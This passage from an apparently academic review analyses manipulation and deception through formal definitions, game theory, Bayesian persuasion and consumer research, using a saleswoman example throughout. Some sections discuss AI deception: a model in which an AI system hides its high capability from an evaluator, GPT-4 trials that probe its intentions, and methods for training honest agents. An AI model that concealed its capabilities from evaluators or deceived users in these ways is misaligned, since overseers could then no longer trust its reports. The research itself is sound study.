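| Sells the last rival machine to an earlier customer (E, with commission) | 12 | Turn the earlier customer away | 2 | 10 | No |
| Hides the rival in the stockroom | 10 | Leave it in the shop | 2 | 10 | Yes |

In the second row, she would have made the earlier sale for its own sake, and the later commission is a welcome side effect. This is still true when the earlier sale is added to the set of outcomes. Guaranteeing that sale alone would empty the shelf and bring the alternative up to 12, so the minimal set leaves out his purchase. The definition therefore distinguishes a shelf that is empty by accident from one emptied on purpose.

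The test also applies to means. In Ward and colleagues' example, a robot that fetches coffee intends every step its plan requires, including getting the beans. Suppose the modeller adds a variable for whether the customer thinks the saleswoman is a neutral adviser, and she believes she would lose some sales if he did not. If he were guaranteed to think her neutral whatever she did, she could declare her commission without losing those sales. She therefore intends him to think her neutral. The definition can express an intention to conceal, but only if the model includes the target's opinion of the influencer as a variable.

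### Reading intention off behaviour

An observer rarely knows an agent's utilities or its beliefs about the world. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition, based on whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed rather than on a comparison of utilities. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

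The behavioural version was tried on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This change in advice counts as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

Another trial shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know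 how to make C-4. Similarly, telling the saleswoman that a customer is certain to buy may also make her wonder why he is asking for advice.

### Belief and deception

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a definition of deception from earlier work by Ward and others. Informally, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one does not share. The formal version has three conditions. With i as the influencer and j as the target, i deceives j about a proposition φ if:

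1. i intentionally causes j's decision;
2. j believes φ, and φ is false;
3. i does not believe φ.

The first condition refers to j's decision rather than j's belief because the definition treats belief as a pattern of behavior. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

Their main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It knows its strength and either defends or retreats. The target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and then decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

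In the equilibrium that Sahbane and colleagues describe, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. The signaller's payoffs show why it has no reason to change:

| Signaller's policy | If strong | If weak | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Retreat when weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Retreat when weak, with no attack guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

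When the signaller defends, the target expects 0.9 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking, so it holds back. Suppose the signaller is weak. If the target were guaranteed not to attack, the honest policy would be worth 3.0, more than the 2.9 from always defending, so the signaller intends the target to hold back. The target acts as it would if it had seen a strong signaller, and it would have attacked if it had seen a weak one, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller does not share that belief, so all three conditions hold.

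Sahbane and colleagues also used the definition in training. One existing method removes the influencer's effect on the target's decision during training, which prevents deception but also teaching, persuasion and coordination. In a second game, where the influencer can gain only by affecting the target's guess, an agent trained this way learned nothing. Their own method rejects candidate policies that fail a check for deception, and it found the best honest policy in both games.

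The behavioural test of belief has some odd results. The target in the war game plays its best response to a signaller that always defends, so it acts like someone who knows that defending reveals nothing and that one defender in ten is weak. One would normally say that the target is betting that the signaller is strong, not that it is convinced of this. The signaller acts the same whether it is strong or weak so, on a strict reading, it has no belief about its own strength, even though it has observed that strength.

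Researchers can also study a language model's beliefs by asking it questions. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, treat consistent answers as evidence of belief. For example, they checked whether a model that agrees that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird also agrees that blackbirds have wings. They warn that such questions give only a narrow view of a model's beliefs, and that the consistency they found may not carry over to other contexts.

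### What the target need not be wrong about

The definition of deception has no condition on what the target believes about the influencer's goal. In the war game, the target can know that the signaller wants to avoid an attack. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), which models deception between agents that reason about each other, comes closer to such a condition. It too defines a deceptive policy as one with which the deceiver knowingly produces a false belief, but the victim also misjudges the intent behind the deceiver's behaviour.

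Case D shows why the omission matters. Everything the customer hears about the machine is true, and it suits him. He thinks that the saleswoman is neutral, but the behavioural test counts this as a belief only if seeing the commission would have changed what he did. The classification therefore depends on which of his decisions the modeller included. If his only decision is what to buy, and he would have bought the same machine anyway, he has no belief about her commission and she has not deceived him about it. If the model also lets him ask for the repair records, and he would have asked had he known of the commission, he has a false belief and she has deceived him.

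*Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) gives a purer example of steering a target by choosing which truths to tell it. The target moves first. Going left could give it 0 or 2, and going right could give it 1 or 3, depending on which outcome the influencer then chooses. The target does not know whether the influencer is rational, so it goes right, where the worst outcome is better. The influencer, following its own interest, then chooses the outcome that gives the target 3 and itself 2.

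Now the influencer truthfully announces that, if the target goes left, it will choose the outcome that gives the target 2. The target's worst outcome on the left is now better than its worst on the right, so the announcement has raised the payoff the target can be sure of. But when the target goes left, it gets 2 instead of 3, while the influencer gets 3 instead of 2.

The same method works in longer games. If each player moves n times, with two options at every move, the influencer needs at most n such announcements to reach any outcome the method can produce. There are 2²ⁿ possible outcomes, so with ten moves each, ten true statements are enough to select any reachable outcome from about a million possibilities. Some outcomes remain out of reach because an announcement works only if it rules out the possibility that was deterring the target.

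The target in these games does not know how the influencer would respond if it went right, so it guards against the worst case without believing anything false. The behavioural test can mistake this caution for a false belief. The target acts as it would if it had seen that going right would get it only 1, and it would have gone right if it had seen that it would get 3. If the modeller represents the influencer's choice on the right as a separate variable, the test therefore attributes a false belief to the target, and the definition classifies a true announcement to a cautious listener as deception.

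If this target had known the influencer's payoffs and trusted the influencer to pursue them, it would have foreseen the 3 on the right and ignored the announcement. To capture this, a definition of deception must include what the target thinks the influencer wants, not just another false belief about the product or the game's outcomes.

### Players with different models of the game

In an ordinary multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), all players know the correct model, and know that the others know it. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. Its framework contains a set of subjective models, each consisting of a game and, for every player, a probability distribution over the models in the set. Because those models also specify players' beliefs, the framework can represent nested beliefs of any depth.

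In their example, an AI system has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability otherwise. It reports either high or low capability, and a human evaluator decides whether to deploy it. Deployment is worth 1 to the system and refusal −1. The evaluator is testing honesty and can see the true capability. Deploying an honest system is worth 1 to the evaluator, deploying a dishonest one −5, and refusing 0. The system wrongly thinks the evaluator is testing for dangerous capabilities. In its model, the evaluator sees only the report, gains 1 from deploying a low-capability system, and loses 5 from deploying a high-capability one.

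Standard methods do not handle this example well. Game theorists usually derive the players' beliefs from a common prior, a single probability distribution that everyone starts from and then updates. No common prior fits here, because the system is certain of a false model. There is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response given that player's own beliefs. But it allows the evaluator the system imagines to act at random, which the system has no reason to expect.

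Foxabbott and colleagues instead limit the depth of the beliefs and solve the game from the innermost layer outwards:

1. The system thinks that the evaluator expects honest reports. An evaluator with that expectation, in the system's model, would deploy whenever the report is "low".
2. The system's best response is always to report low capability, and it expects deployment every time.
3. The real evaluator predicts this, compares the report with the true capability and deploys only if they match.

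A highly capable system therefore hides its capability and, to its surprise, the evaluator refuses to deploy it.

The sale fits the same framework. In the true model, the saleswoman earns 10 from this machine and 2 from the rival. In a second model, she earns the same from both. The customer is certain of the true model in case A and of the second in case D, and a wary customer gives some probability to each. We can also apply Ward and colleagues' test of intention inside the second model. She gains nothing there by steering the customer towards one machine over the other, so by this test she does not intend to sell him this one. The customer in case D believes the same about her.

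*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) reviews an older approach that also gives each player a separate version of the game. In a first-level hypergame, nobody realises that the versions differ. At the second level, at least one player does, as the saleswoman does in case D. A player's version may also lack options that exist, as in the survey's example of a rock-paper-scissors player who does not recognise scissors as a move.

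These frameworks supply part of what the definition of deception lacks, because they can represent a target who is wrong or unsure about the influencer's goal, but they do not make this a condition for manipulation. Foxabbott and colleagues define neither intention nor deception, and they leave the modeller to combine their models with Ward and colleagues' test. The players also hold their beliefs about one another from the start of the game. The customer in case D therefore begins with the wrong model of the saleswoman, whether she caused it by posing as a neutral adviser or he already had it when he arrived. The framework also does not explain how he could work out her goal from what she says about the running costs and what she leaves out.

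## How a target works out what the influencer wants

A customer cannot see what a saleswoman intends, but he can notice what she recommends and leaves out, and ask why someone would talk that way. Inferring what an agent wants from what it does is called goal recognition. Most formal models of it use Bayes's rule, which specifies how someone should update their beliefs after an observation.

### From the message back to the goal

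The customer starts with a prior, the probability he gives to each goal the saleswoman might have before she speaks. He also needs a likelihood for each goal, which is the probability that someone with that goal would say what she says. Since her message may depend on the machines as well as on her goal, he has to consider every combination of a goal and a state of the world:

P(goal, world | message) ∝ P(goal) × P(world) × P(message | goal, world)

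The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". He multiplies the three numbers for each combination, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1. The formula assumes that, before she speaks, learning her goal would not change his beliefs about the machines. After she speaks, he has new beliefs about both her goal and the machines.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) applies this method to an observer who watches an agent act over several steps. A program lists every combination of a goal and a starting state, weights each by its prior probability, and multiplies that weight by the likelihood of each new action. The observer assumes the agent knows its surroundings perfectly. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) drops this assumption, so the observer must also infer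 the agent's beliefs. This would matter in a shop, where a saleswoman who recommends the worse machine may want a commission or may be wrong about the machines.

Allowing for mistakes makes the calculation much larger. To keep the number of possible beliefs finite, the model divides the agent's confidence into equal parts and allows every way of distributing them over the starting states. With ten parts and ten states, there are 92,378 possible beliefs, and the observer has to combine each with every goal and every state.

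### A seller who may be on commission

In a smaller example, a shop stocks products A and B, and A is better with probability 0.5. With probability 0.5, independently of which product is better, the seller is on commission and always recommends A. Otherwise, she recommends A only if it is better. There are four possible combinations of better product and seller type. In this case, the seller recommends A.

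| Seller | Better product | Prior | Likelihood of recommending A | Prior × likelihood | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On commission | A | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| On commission | B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Not on commission | A | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| Not on commission | B | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A customer who reasons this way believes with probability 2/3 that A is better. He also believes with probability 2/3 that the seller is on commission, because a seller on commission was more likely to recommend A. A customer who takes the advice at face value assumes that she would recommend A only if it were better, so he becomes certain that A is better and learns nothing about whether she is on commission.

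Suppose each customer buys A only if he is at least 75% sure that it is better. Then the customer who takes her at her word buys it, but the one who considers her motive does not. If 60% is enough, both buy, and an observer can't tell from their behaviour which of them considered her motive.

An observer could still tell the two customers apart by changing the circumstances. For the customer who considers the saleswoman's motive, belief in A after the recommendation is 1/(1 + c), where c is his prior probability that she is on commission. If the observer tells both customers that four in five sellers work on commission, his belief falls to about 0.56 and he stops buying even at the lower threshold, while the other customer ignores the information and still buys. If c is 1, the recommendation leaves his belief at 0.5. A saleswoman who declares her commission, as in case A, therefore can't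 change his belief with a bare recommendation and needs figures that he can check.

Watching an influencer make several recommendations can reveal a motive that a single one leaves in doubt. Before asking about washing machines, the customer might overhear the seller advise other people on a fridge, an oven and a dryer. Each time she recommends the same maker, whose product is best with probability 0.5. For each appliance, a seller without a commission is half as likely to recommend that maker as a seller with one, so the probability that she is on commission rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9.

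In case D, the hidden commission, the seller's silence about the machine's repair record is also evidence. Suppose the customer thinks the record is equally likely to be good or bad. He expects a seller on commission to show it only if it is good, and any other seller to show it nine times in ten, whatever it contains. If she leaves it out, his probability that she is on commission rises from 1/2 to 5/6, and his probability that the record is bad rises from 1/2 to 11/12. But he can draw these conclusions only if he notices that the record is missing, and a customer who has never thought of repair records won't notice.

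*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models a listener who suspects that a speaker wants him to reach a particular conclusion. A speaker with strong evidence would probably have used it, so the listener discounts weak evidence and may end up believing the conclusion less than before. For example, if a saleswoman keen to sell a machine can find nothing better to praise than the colour of its door, the customer has reason to worry about the rest of it.

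### A judge who knows what the prosecutor wants

So far, recognising the influencer's goal has protected the customer. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that an influencer can gain even when the target knows its goal and method. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information rather than by changing incentives, so the threat in case C does not count as persuasion in this literature.

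In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge values convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent equally. The prosecutor and the judge both start with a probability of guilt of 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full result. The judge sees both the prosecutor's choice and the result.

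The best investigation for him always reports "guilty" if the defendant is guilty. If the defendant is innocent, it reports "innocent" with probability 4/7 and "guilty" with probability 3/7. The judge then reasons as follows:

1. A report of "guilty" has probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.
2. After that report, the probability of guilt is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. She is indifferent between the verdicts, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor prefers, so she convicts.
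3. After a report of "innocent", she is certain of innocence and acquits.

The judge convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent. This is consistent with Bayes's rule, which requires only that her beliefs average out to the prior probability of guilt: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. A complete investigation would make her certain of guilt in 30% of cases. Because she will convict when she is only 50% sure, the prosecutor gets twice as many convictions from an investigation that leaves her 50% sure in 60% of cases.

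The table compares her with a judge who takes every report at face value. It also adds a sham investigation that reports "guilty" regardless of the facts.

| Investigation | Convictions, judge who knows the method | Correct verdicts | Convictions, face-value judge | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Complete | 30% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Best for the prosecutor, if the judge knows the method | 60% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
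| Always reports "guilty" | 0% | 70% | 100% | 30% |

The two judges reach the same verdicts under the investigation that Kamenica and Gentzkow describe, although the judge who knows the method is only half sure of guilt when convicting and the other is certain. Their verdicts differ under the sham investigation, because the judge who knows the method ignores it and the other convicts everybody.

Knowing the prosecutor's aim and method therefore keeps the judge from doing worse, on average, than she would with no report. He can still raise the conviction rate from 0 to 60%, and she doesn't benefit, because she is right exactly as often as she would be without the report. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the word "manipulating" for what the sender intends, although the sender hides nothing about that intention. Under a definition that requires concealment, their prosecutor persuades the judge without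 manipulating her.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's result depends on the prosecutor being unable to suppress or alter the findings. They think this is a reasonable approximation where the law compels disclosure, where researchers must register a trial in advance, or where the target watches the test, as when a software company offers a limited free version. They also prove that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies senders whose commitment is only partly credible and finds that their messages persuade less.

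The saleswoman has the same problem. If the customer is certain that she is on commission, what she says leaves his belief that A is better at 0.5. She can still persuade him if an independent laboratory tests product A and publishes every result. She could choose a test that A always passes if it is better and passes one time in three if it is worse. A pass would then raise his belief to 0.75, which is enough for the stricter customer to buy. Product A passes two times in three overall, so she usually makes the sale without hiding her interest or the weakness of the test.

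*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) tries to achieve this kind of influence in conversation, without prior commitment. The persuader describes how its messages depend on the facts, sends a message, and can then spell out the inference the target should draw. The target must still decide whether to believe the description, and a persuader with something to gain has a reason to misdescribe its method.

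Even a prosecutor who can commit himself needs to know how the judge decides. Robertson studies a judge for whom the loss from a wrongful conviction weighs more than the gain from a just verdict. The prosecutor can benefit even if she is extremely loss-averse, provided he does not underestimate her loss aversion. For example, if she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.6, an investigation that raises her estimate only to 0.5 never produces a conviction, while one designed for the right threshold produces a conviction in half of all cases.

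People may also respond to evidence less than Bayes's rule requires. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) simulates such receivers, including one whose responsiveness parameter is 0.304. In the standard version of this model, the receiver raises the likelihood ratio of the evidence to the power of this parameter. For a report of "guilty", that ratio is 7/3, so a judge with a parameter of 0.304 would raise the probability of guilt only from 0.3 to about 0.36, and would acquit.

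### Reasoning one level deeper

The prosecutor predicts how the judge will read a report, and the judge considers why the prosecutor chose that investigation. A modeller has to decide how many levels of this mutual reasoning to include.

One framework for this problem, the interactive POMDP, extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An agent in a POMDP cannot see the state of the world directly, so it keeps a probability distribution over possible states, updates it after each observation, and chooses actions for their expected long-run reward. In an interactive POMDP, the distribution also covers possible models of the other agents. Each model contains another agent's beliefs, goals and way of choosing, which may include beliefs about the first agent. *ℵ-IPOMDP*, the model of deception mentioned earlier, builds on this framework.

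As Foxabbott and colleagues do, modellers limit the depth of these beliefs and solve the innermost layer first. A level-0 agent doesn't model anybody else's reasoning, and an agent at a higher level models the others as reasoning at lower levels. In the commission example, the levels might look like this:

- The level-0 customer believes whatever the seller recommends.
- The level-1 seller, if she is on commission, expects this and always recommends A.
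- The level-2 customer knows that some sellers do this. His belief stops at 2/3, and if he needs to be 75% sure, he does not buy.
- The level-3 seller expects him to think about her motives, so she first gives him a reason to trust her.

Suppose the buyer asks about the shop's own descaler, on which the seller would also earn a little, and she tells him not to bother with it. He thinks a seller who is not on commission would say this half the time, and a seller on commission 10% of the time. His probability that she is on commission drops from 1/2 to 1/6. When she then recommends product A, his belief that it is better rises to 6/7, or about 0.86, and he buys it.

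The customer considered the right motive and updated correctly, but his model of how a seller on commission behaves was one level too shallow. The remark about the descaler worked only because he tried to recognise the seller's goal. A level-4 customer would expect a seller on commission to give up a small sale for a large one. If he thinks she would make the remark as often as an honest seller would, he learns nothing from it, his belief in A stops at 2/3, and he keeps his money.

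Reasoning more deeply helps the seller only if she judges the customer's level correctly. A level-0 customer would have bought product A anyway, so she would have given up the descaler sale for nothing. With a level-4 customer, she would lose both sales.

This customer, unlike the one in case D, has considered what she may want and has missed only how she is influencing him. A model that records only whether the target has considered the influencer's goal would therefore overstate how well informed he is.

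### Planning with a model of the target's mind

Several researchers have designed artificial agents that plan such influence. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, define deception as intending to make another agent believe something that the deceiver believes to be false, in order to reach a further goal. Their deceiver, Donald, has a model of what the target, Ivan, already believes. When Ivan asks him a question, Donald works through the possible answers:

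1. He picks an answer and assumes that Ivan will believe it.
2. He adds it to Ivan's other beliefs, as he understands them, and works out what Ivan would conclude.
3. If this is the false conclusion he wants, he estimates his chance of success. He multiplies the probability that Ivan trusts him by his confidence in his model of Ivan's mind.
4. If the estimate is high enough, he gives the answer. Otherwise he tries another, and if no answer qualifies, he does not attempt deception.

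A reckless deceiver goes ahead once his estimate reaches 0.25, and a cautious one waits until it reaches 0.75. If Donald puts Ivan's trust at 0.8 and his own confidence at 0.9, his estimate is 0.72, so he will try only if he is reckless. Sarkadi and colleagues require a deceiver to model the target's mind, so if Ivan reaches a false conclusion that Donald could not have foreseen, it counts as an accident rather than deception.

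Ivan is a less sophisticated target. If he is credulous, he believes an answer when his trust in Donald is at least 0.25. If he is sceptical, he needs 0.75. Below his threshold, he believes the opposite of what Donald tells him. The commission example shows why believing the opposite is a poor defence. A seller who always recommends A gives no information about which product is better, so a distrustful customer should go back to a probability of 0.5 that A is better. If he concluded instead that B must be better, she could sell him A by praising B. Ivan's level of trust doesn't represent what Donald wants, so it can't help him avoid this mistake.

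A deceiver can also plan backwards from the behaviour it wants. Benke, Papasimeon and Miller (2021), in *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems*, propose this for military simulations, though they do not implement it. The agent first imagines that its opponent is cooperative and works out which of the opponent's actions would help the agent reach its goal. It then works out what the opponent would have to believe to act that way, and looks for uncertainties and biases that could produce those beliefs. In case D, the action is buying this machine, the belief is that the saleswoman is neutral, and the uncertainty is about how shops pay their staff, which customers rarely know. Benke and colleagues contrast their proposal with earlier work in which deception was itself the goal, and success meant making the observer's goal recognition less accurate.

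In *An Agent Framework for Manipulation Games*, Torres (2021) treats goal recognition as part of how manipulation works. Players with hidden goals exchange information to steer one another's reasoning and plans. Each agent draws conclusions from new information, reassesses what the others want, and revises its own plans. An agent that knows the others reason this way can supply information that leads them to adopt plans that serve its own goals.

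In Torres's example, Aisha has hidden an artefact in a room that belongs to Bo Yang's squad and wants to get it back unseen. She tells Chinira, who commands them both, that the approaching enemy squad includes a spirit, and that a ritual from a book can defeat it. She does not mention that the claim comes from an unreliable source. Chinira decides to fetch the book herself and orders Bo Yang to stay in the garrison. Bo Yang already thinks that Chinira cares only about promoting herself. If he explains the order by that motive, he is trying to recognise the wrong person's goal, because Aisha set the plan in motion.

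One experiment suggests that an influencer can persuade a target without the good model of it that these designs assume is necessary. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), a persuader tried to get a human target to choose a particular proposal. The persuader was either told what the target knew and wanted or had to find out. Without this information, OpenAI's language model o3 succeeded in 51% of games and human persuaders in 34%. With it, human persuaders succeeded in 35%, and neither o3's success rate nor theirs changed significantly.

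In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the target was a program that chose rationally, and human persuaders did much better than o3 when they had to discover the target's state of mind. This suggests that o3 influenced people in a way that did not depend on working out what they knew and wanted. Each condition had only 35 to 62 games, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the extra information. Still, a definition of manipulation that requires the influencer to plan with detailed beliefs about the target's mind may exclude some effective influencers.

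### When people suspect a motive

In consumer research, the main account of how people recognise a persuader's motives is Friestad and Wright's *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994). They argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and how they use this knowledge to cope. Consumers combine this knowledge with what they know about the product and the particular seller, and it can change with experience. After several salespeople have each stressed how much they have in common with him, a customer may start to treat such remarks as a sales tactic. In Bayesian terms, he has changed his estimate of how likely someone who wants a sale is to make that remark.

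Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that whether consumers apply what they know about persuasion depends on how easily a persuasive motive comes to mind and how much attention they can spare. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, the experiments varied whether a salesperson flattered a customer before or after a purchase. They also compared customers, who were busy with the transaction, with observers, who had nothing else to do.

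When a salesperson flattered customers before the purchase, both customers and observers suspected a motive and thought the salesperson less sincere. When the flattery came afterwards, customers were less suspicious than observers. Reminding busy customers of persuasive motives, in a context unrelated to the sale, made them more suspicious, but reminding people only of persuasive tactics did not have this effect.

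These results are a problem for the Bayesian model, in which an agent draws every inference that its prior and likelihoods allow. The customers in the experiments had the relevant knowledge but didn't always use it. A saleswoman could therefore avoid suspicion by keeping her customer busy, without hiding her commission or telling him anything false. To represent this, a model has to distinguish what the target could work out from what he does work out.

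Other experiments found that people were too suspicious. In *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (Main, 2004), people who read scenarios distrusted flattery after a purchase more than Main thought was warranted. Customers in a real shop reacted negatively to flattery, almost equally before and after the purchase. Criticism before the flattery improved their reaction only slightly. UBC News describes similar experiments by Main and two colleagues at a sunglasses kiosk on a Canadian campus, with 102 students as customers.

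Main calls this excess suspicion the "sinister attribution error", but whether it is an error depends on how likely the customer thinks a compliment would be with and without an ulterior motive. A compliment after the sale could still discourage him from returning the glasses or encourage him to come back. If disinterested people rarely praise a stranger's sunglasses, the compliment is evidence of a motive even after he has paid.

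The most common finding in *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), which combines the results of many studies, is that recognising a motive makes people think less of the seller or the product, though results vary considerably. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues analysed 61 papers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* and found that telling people that content was sponsored worsened their attitudes to the brand.

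A message can influence people even when they recognise its purpose. In one set of experiments, participants read an advertisement for a new department store that praised their sense of style. Scientific American reports that the great majority recognised this as flattery intended to sell clothes. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010), 54% of participants who chose between coupons immediately took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose after a delay.

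The delay may have given participants time to forget their suspicion, so the higher figure doesn't show that they were still thinking of the motive when they chose. Another experiment addresses this more directly. When participants learned of drawbacks such as high prices, their stated opinion of the store fell, but the favourable associations that the flattery had created did not weaken. Writing about one of their own good qualities before reading the advertisement made participants less susceptible to the flattery.

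## How a target takes on another agent's goal

A customer can know a saleswoman's goal without adopting it. He knows her goal in both case A (the declared interest) and case B (the favour), but he buys because of it only in case B. To separate these cases, a model has to represent how one agent's goal can become another agent's reason for acting.

The cognitive scientists Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi call taking on another agent's goal "goal adoption" (*Cognitive and Social Action*, 1995). In *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing* (2013), Castelfranchi uses this concept to explain how rules get people to do things they had no desire to do.

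### Wanting something because someone else wants it

On the simplest definition, an agent adopts another's goal when he believes that she has it and comes to have it himself just because he believes this. Castelfranchi notes that this might also cover imitation. A child who wants an ice cream because her brother wants one has the same kind of goal as he has, but she isn't trying to get him an ice cream. His improved version therefore makes the other agent's success part of the goal. With i as the influencer, j as the target and Gᵢp for "i has the goal that p", it is:

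j adopts i's goal p if and only if j has the goal that i obtains p, relative to the belief BⱼGᵢp.

Agent i obtains p only if p comes true and i knows that it has. Agent j's goal is "relative to" his belief in the sense that he wants i to obtain p because he thinks she wants it, and only for as long as he thinks so.

Because of this dependence, we can find out what the target is acting on by removing the influencer's goal. Suppose that the customer in case B is about to pay when he hears that another sale has just filled her quota. He no longer has a reason to buy this model and may as well look at the rival. In case A, he buys the machine even if the maker cancels her commission, because the running costs haven't changed. Ward and colleagues' test of intention instead guarantees an outcome to find out what the influencer wants.

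In case C, if the saleswoman stopped caring about the sale and dropped her threat, the customer would walk out. He has therefore adopted her goal, however much he resents it. This is a wide use of "adopt", but an intended one, since Castelfranchi insists that adoption need not be benevolent. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, a set of lecture slides, separates the adopter's motive from the goals that follow from it. Applied to the sale, the layers look like this:

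| Layer | Case B, the favour | Case C, the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | To help someone who has asked | To keep his landlord from hearing about the sublet flat |
| Adoptive goal | That she gets the sale she wants | That she gets the sale she wants |
| Adopted goal | That she sells this model | That she sells this model |
| Intention | To buy it | To buy it |

The two columns differ only in the motive. Case A has no adoptive goal, because the customer's wish for cheap laundry leads straight to his intention to buy. The requirement that she know of her success matters most in case C, because she would still ring his landlord if he bought the machine without her finding out.

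### Motives for adopting a goal

Castelfranchi classifies goal adoption by its motive. Adoption is altruistic, or benevolent, when the adopter expects no personal benefit, which Castelfranchi thinks is rare. It is instrumental when it serves the adopter's own goals. His example is Adam Smith's butcher and baker, who supply our dinner out of self-interest. Adoption is cooperative when two agents depend on each other to achieve the same goal, as when both want a table moved and neither can lift it alone.

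Castelfranchi distinguishes cooperation from instrumental goal adoption, even though each partner gains from cooperating, because the incentives differ. A trader may do better by cheating the other side, but someone who cheats a partner in a common goal also undermines his own goal.

The customer in case C adopts the saleswoman's goal for an instrumental reason. In case B, his motive could be altruistic, or he might hope she will remember him when the machine needs repair. None of the five sales is cooperative in this sense.

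Adopting another person's goal is also different from doing something that happens to suit them. In one of Castelfranchi's examples, a pregnant woman on a bus wants a passenger's seat. If he gets off because the bus has reached his stop, she gets the seat but he has not adopted her goal. If he stands up because she wants to sit down, he has adopted it, whether he acts out of pity, affection, fear of her or a desire for the two dollars she has offered.

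The woman in the example thinks she has a right to the seat and wants him to give it up for that reason, so none of these motives would satisfy her. She would also owe him gratitude if he acted from pity, but nothing if he was respecting her right. An influencer can therefore have a goal about why the target acts as well as what he does. The saleswoman in case D needs her customer to choose the machine for its merits, as he understands them, because any thought of what she wants might put him off.

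### Complying with a request

Someone who makes a request wants something done and also wants the other person to adopt that goal. Castelfranchi uses the word "adhesion" for cases where the target adopts the goal partly because he knows she wants him to. The target then needs beliefs about both her goal and what she wants from him. Adhesion also presupposes some agreement between them, unlike help, which people can give unasked and even against the recipient's wishes.

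Case B is adhesion, because she asks and he agrees. Suppose instead that he overhears her telling a colleague that she is one sale short, says nothing and buys the machine to help her. He has adopted her goal without being asked. She has influenced him, but she did not mean to and may never find out. So the fact that a target acts for the influencer's sake does not show that she intended him to.

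An agent can also adopt a goal without knowing what it is for. Castelfranchi argues that people usually obey norms this way, without sharing or even understanding their purpose. A customer can do the same with a request. If the saleswoman in case B has invented the quota and really wants a commission, the customer is wrong only about why she wants to sell this model. He still knows that she wants to sell it, and he buys it for that reason.

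### Dependence as a reason to influence

An influencer has a reason to work on somebody else's goals when she cannot reach her own without that person. Miceli and Cesta (1993), in *Strategic Social Planning*, build this idea into a design for an artificial agent that looks for help. On their definition, i depends on j for an action a, with regard to a goal p, when:

- i has the goal p;
- i cannot do a, but j can;
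- if j does a, p will eventually come true.

An agent i that believes it depends on j in this way acquires the goal that j do a. Since agents do only what they want to do, i also acquires the goal that j want to do a (GᵢGⱼa, where a stands for "j does a"). In the shop, the saleswoman wants a commission that she can't earn by buying the machine herself, so she wants the customer to want to buy it. Dependence can also pass along a chain. The maker needs her to sell the machine, which requires a buyer, so the maker depends on the customer and has a reason to pay her for influencing him.

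The word "believes" matters because an agent can overlook a real dependence or imagine one. Castelfranchi's slides distinguish the dependence that exists between agents from the dependence they are aware of. In one version of case E, the saleswoman earns a commission but hasn't thought about the customer. When she sold the last rival machine, her commission already depended on what he would do, but she did not believe that it did, so she had no goal of influencing him.

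Once an agent wants someone's help, it has to find or create the willingness to give it. In Miceli and Cesta's example, John needs an e-mail server restarted and cannot do it, but his colleague Carol can. He has several options:

- He can exploit what she is going to do anyway. If Carol needs her own e-mail, he waits until she restarts the server for herself.
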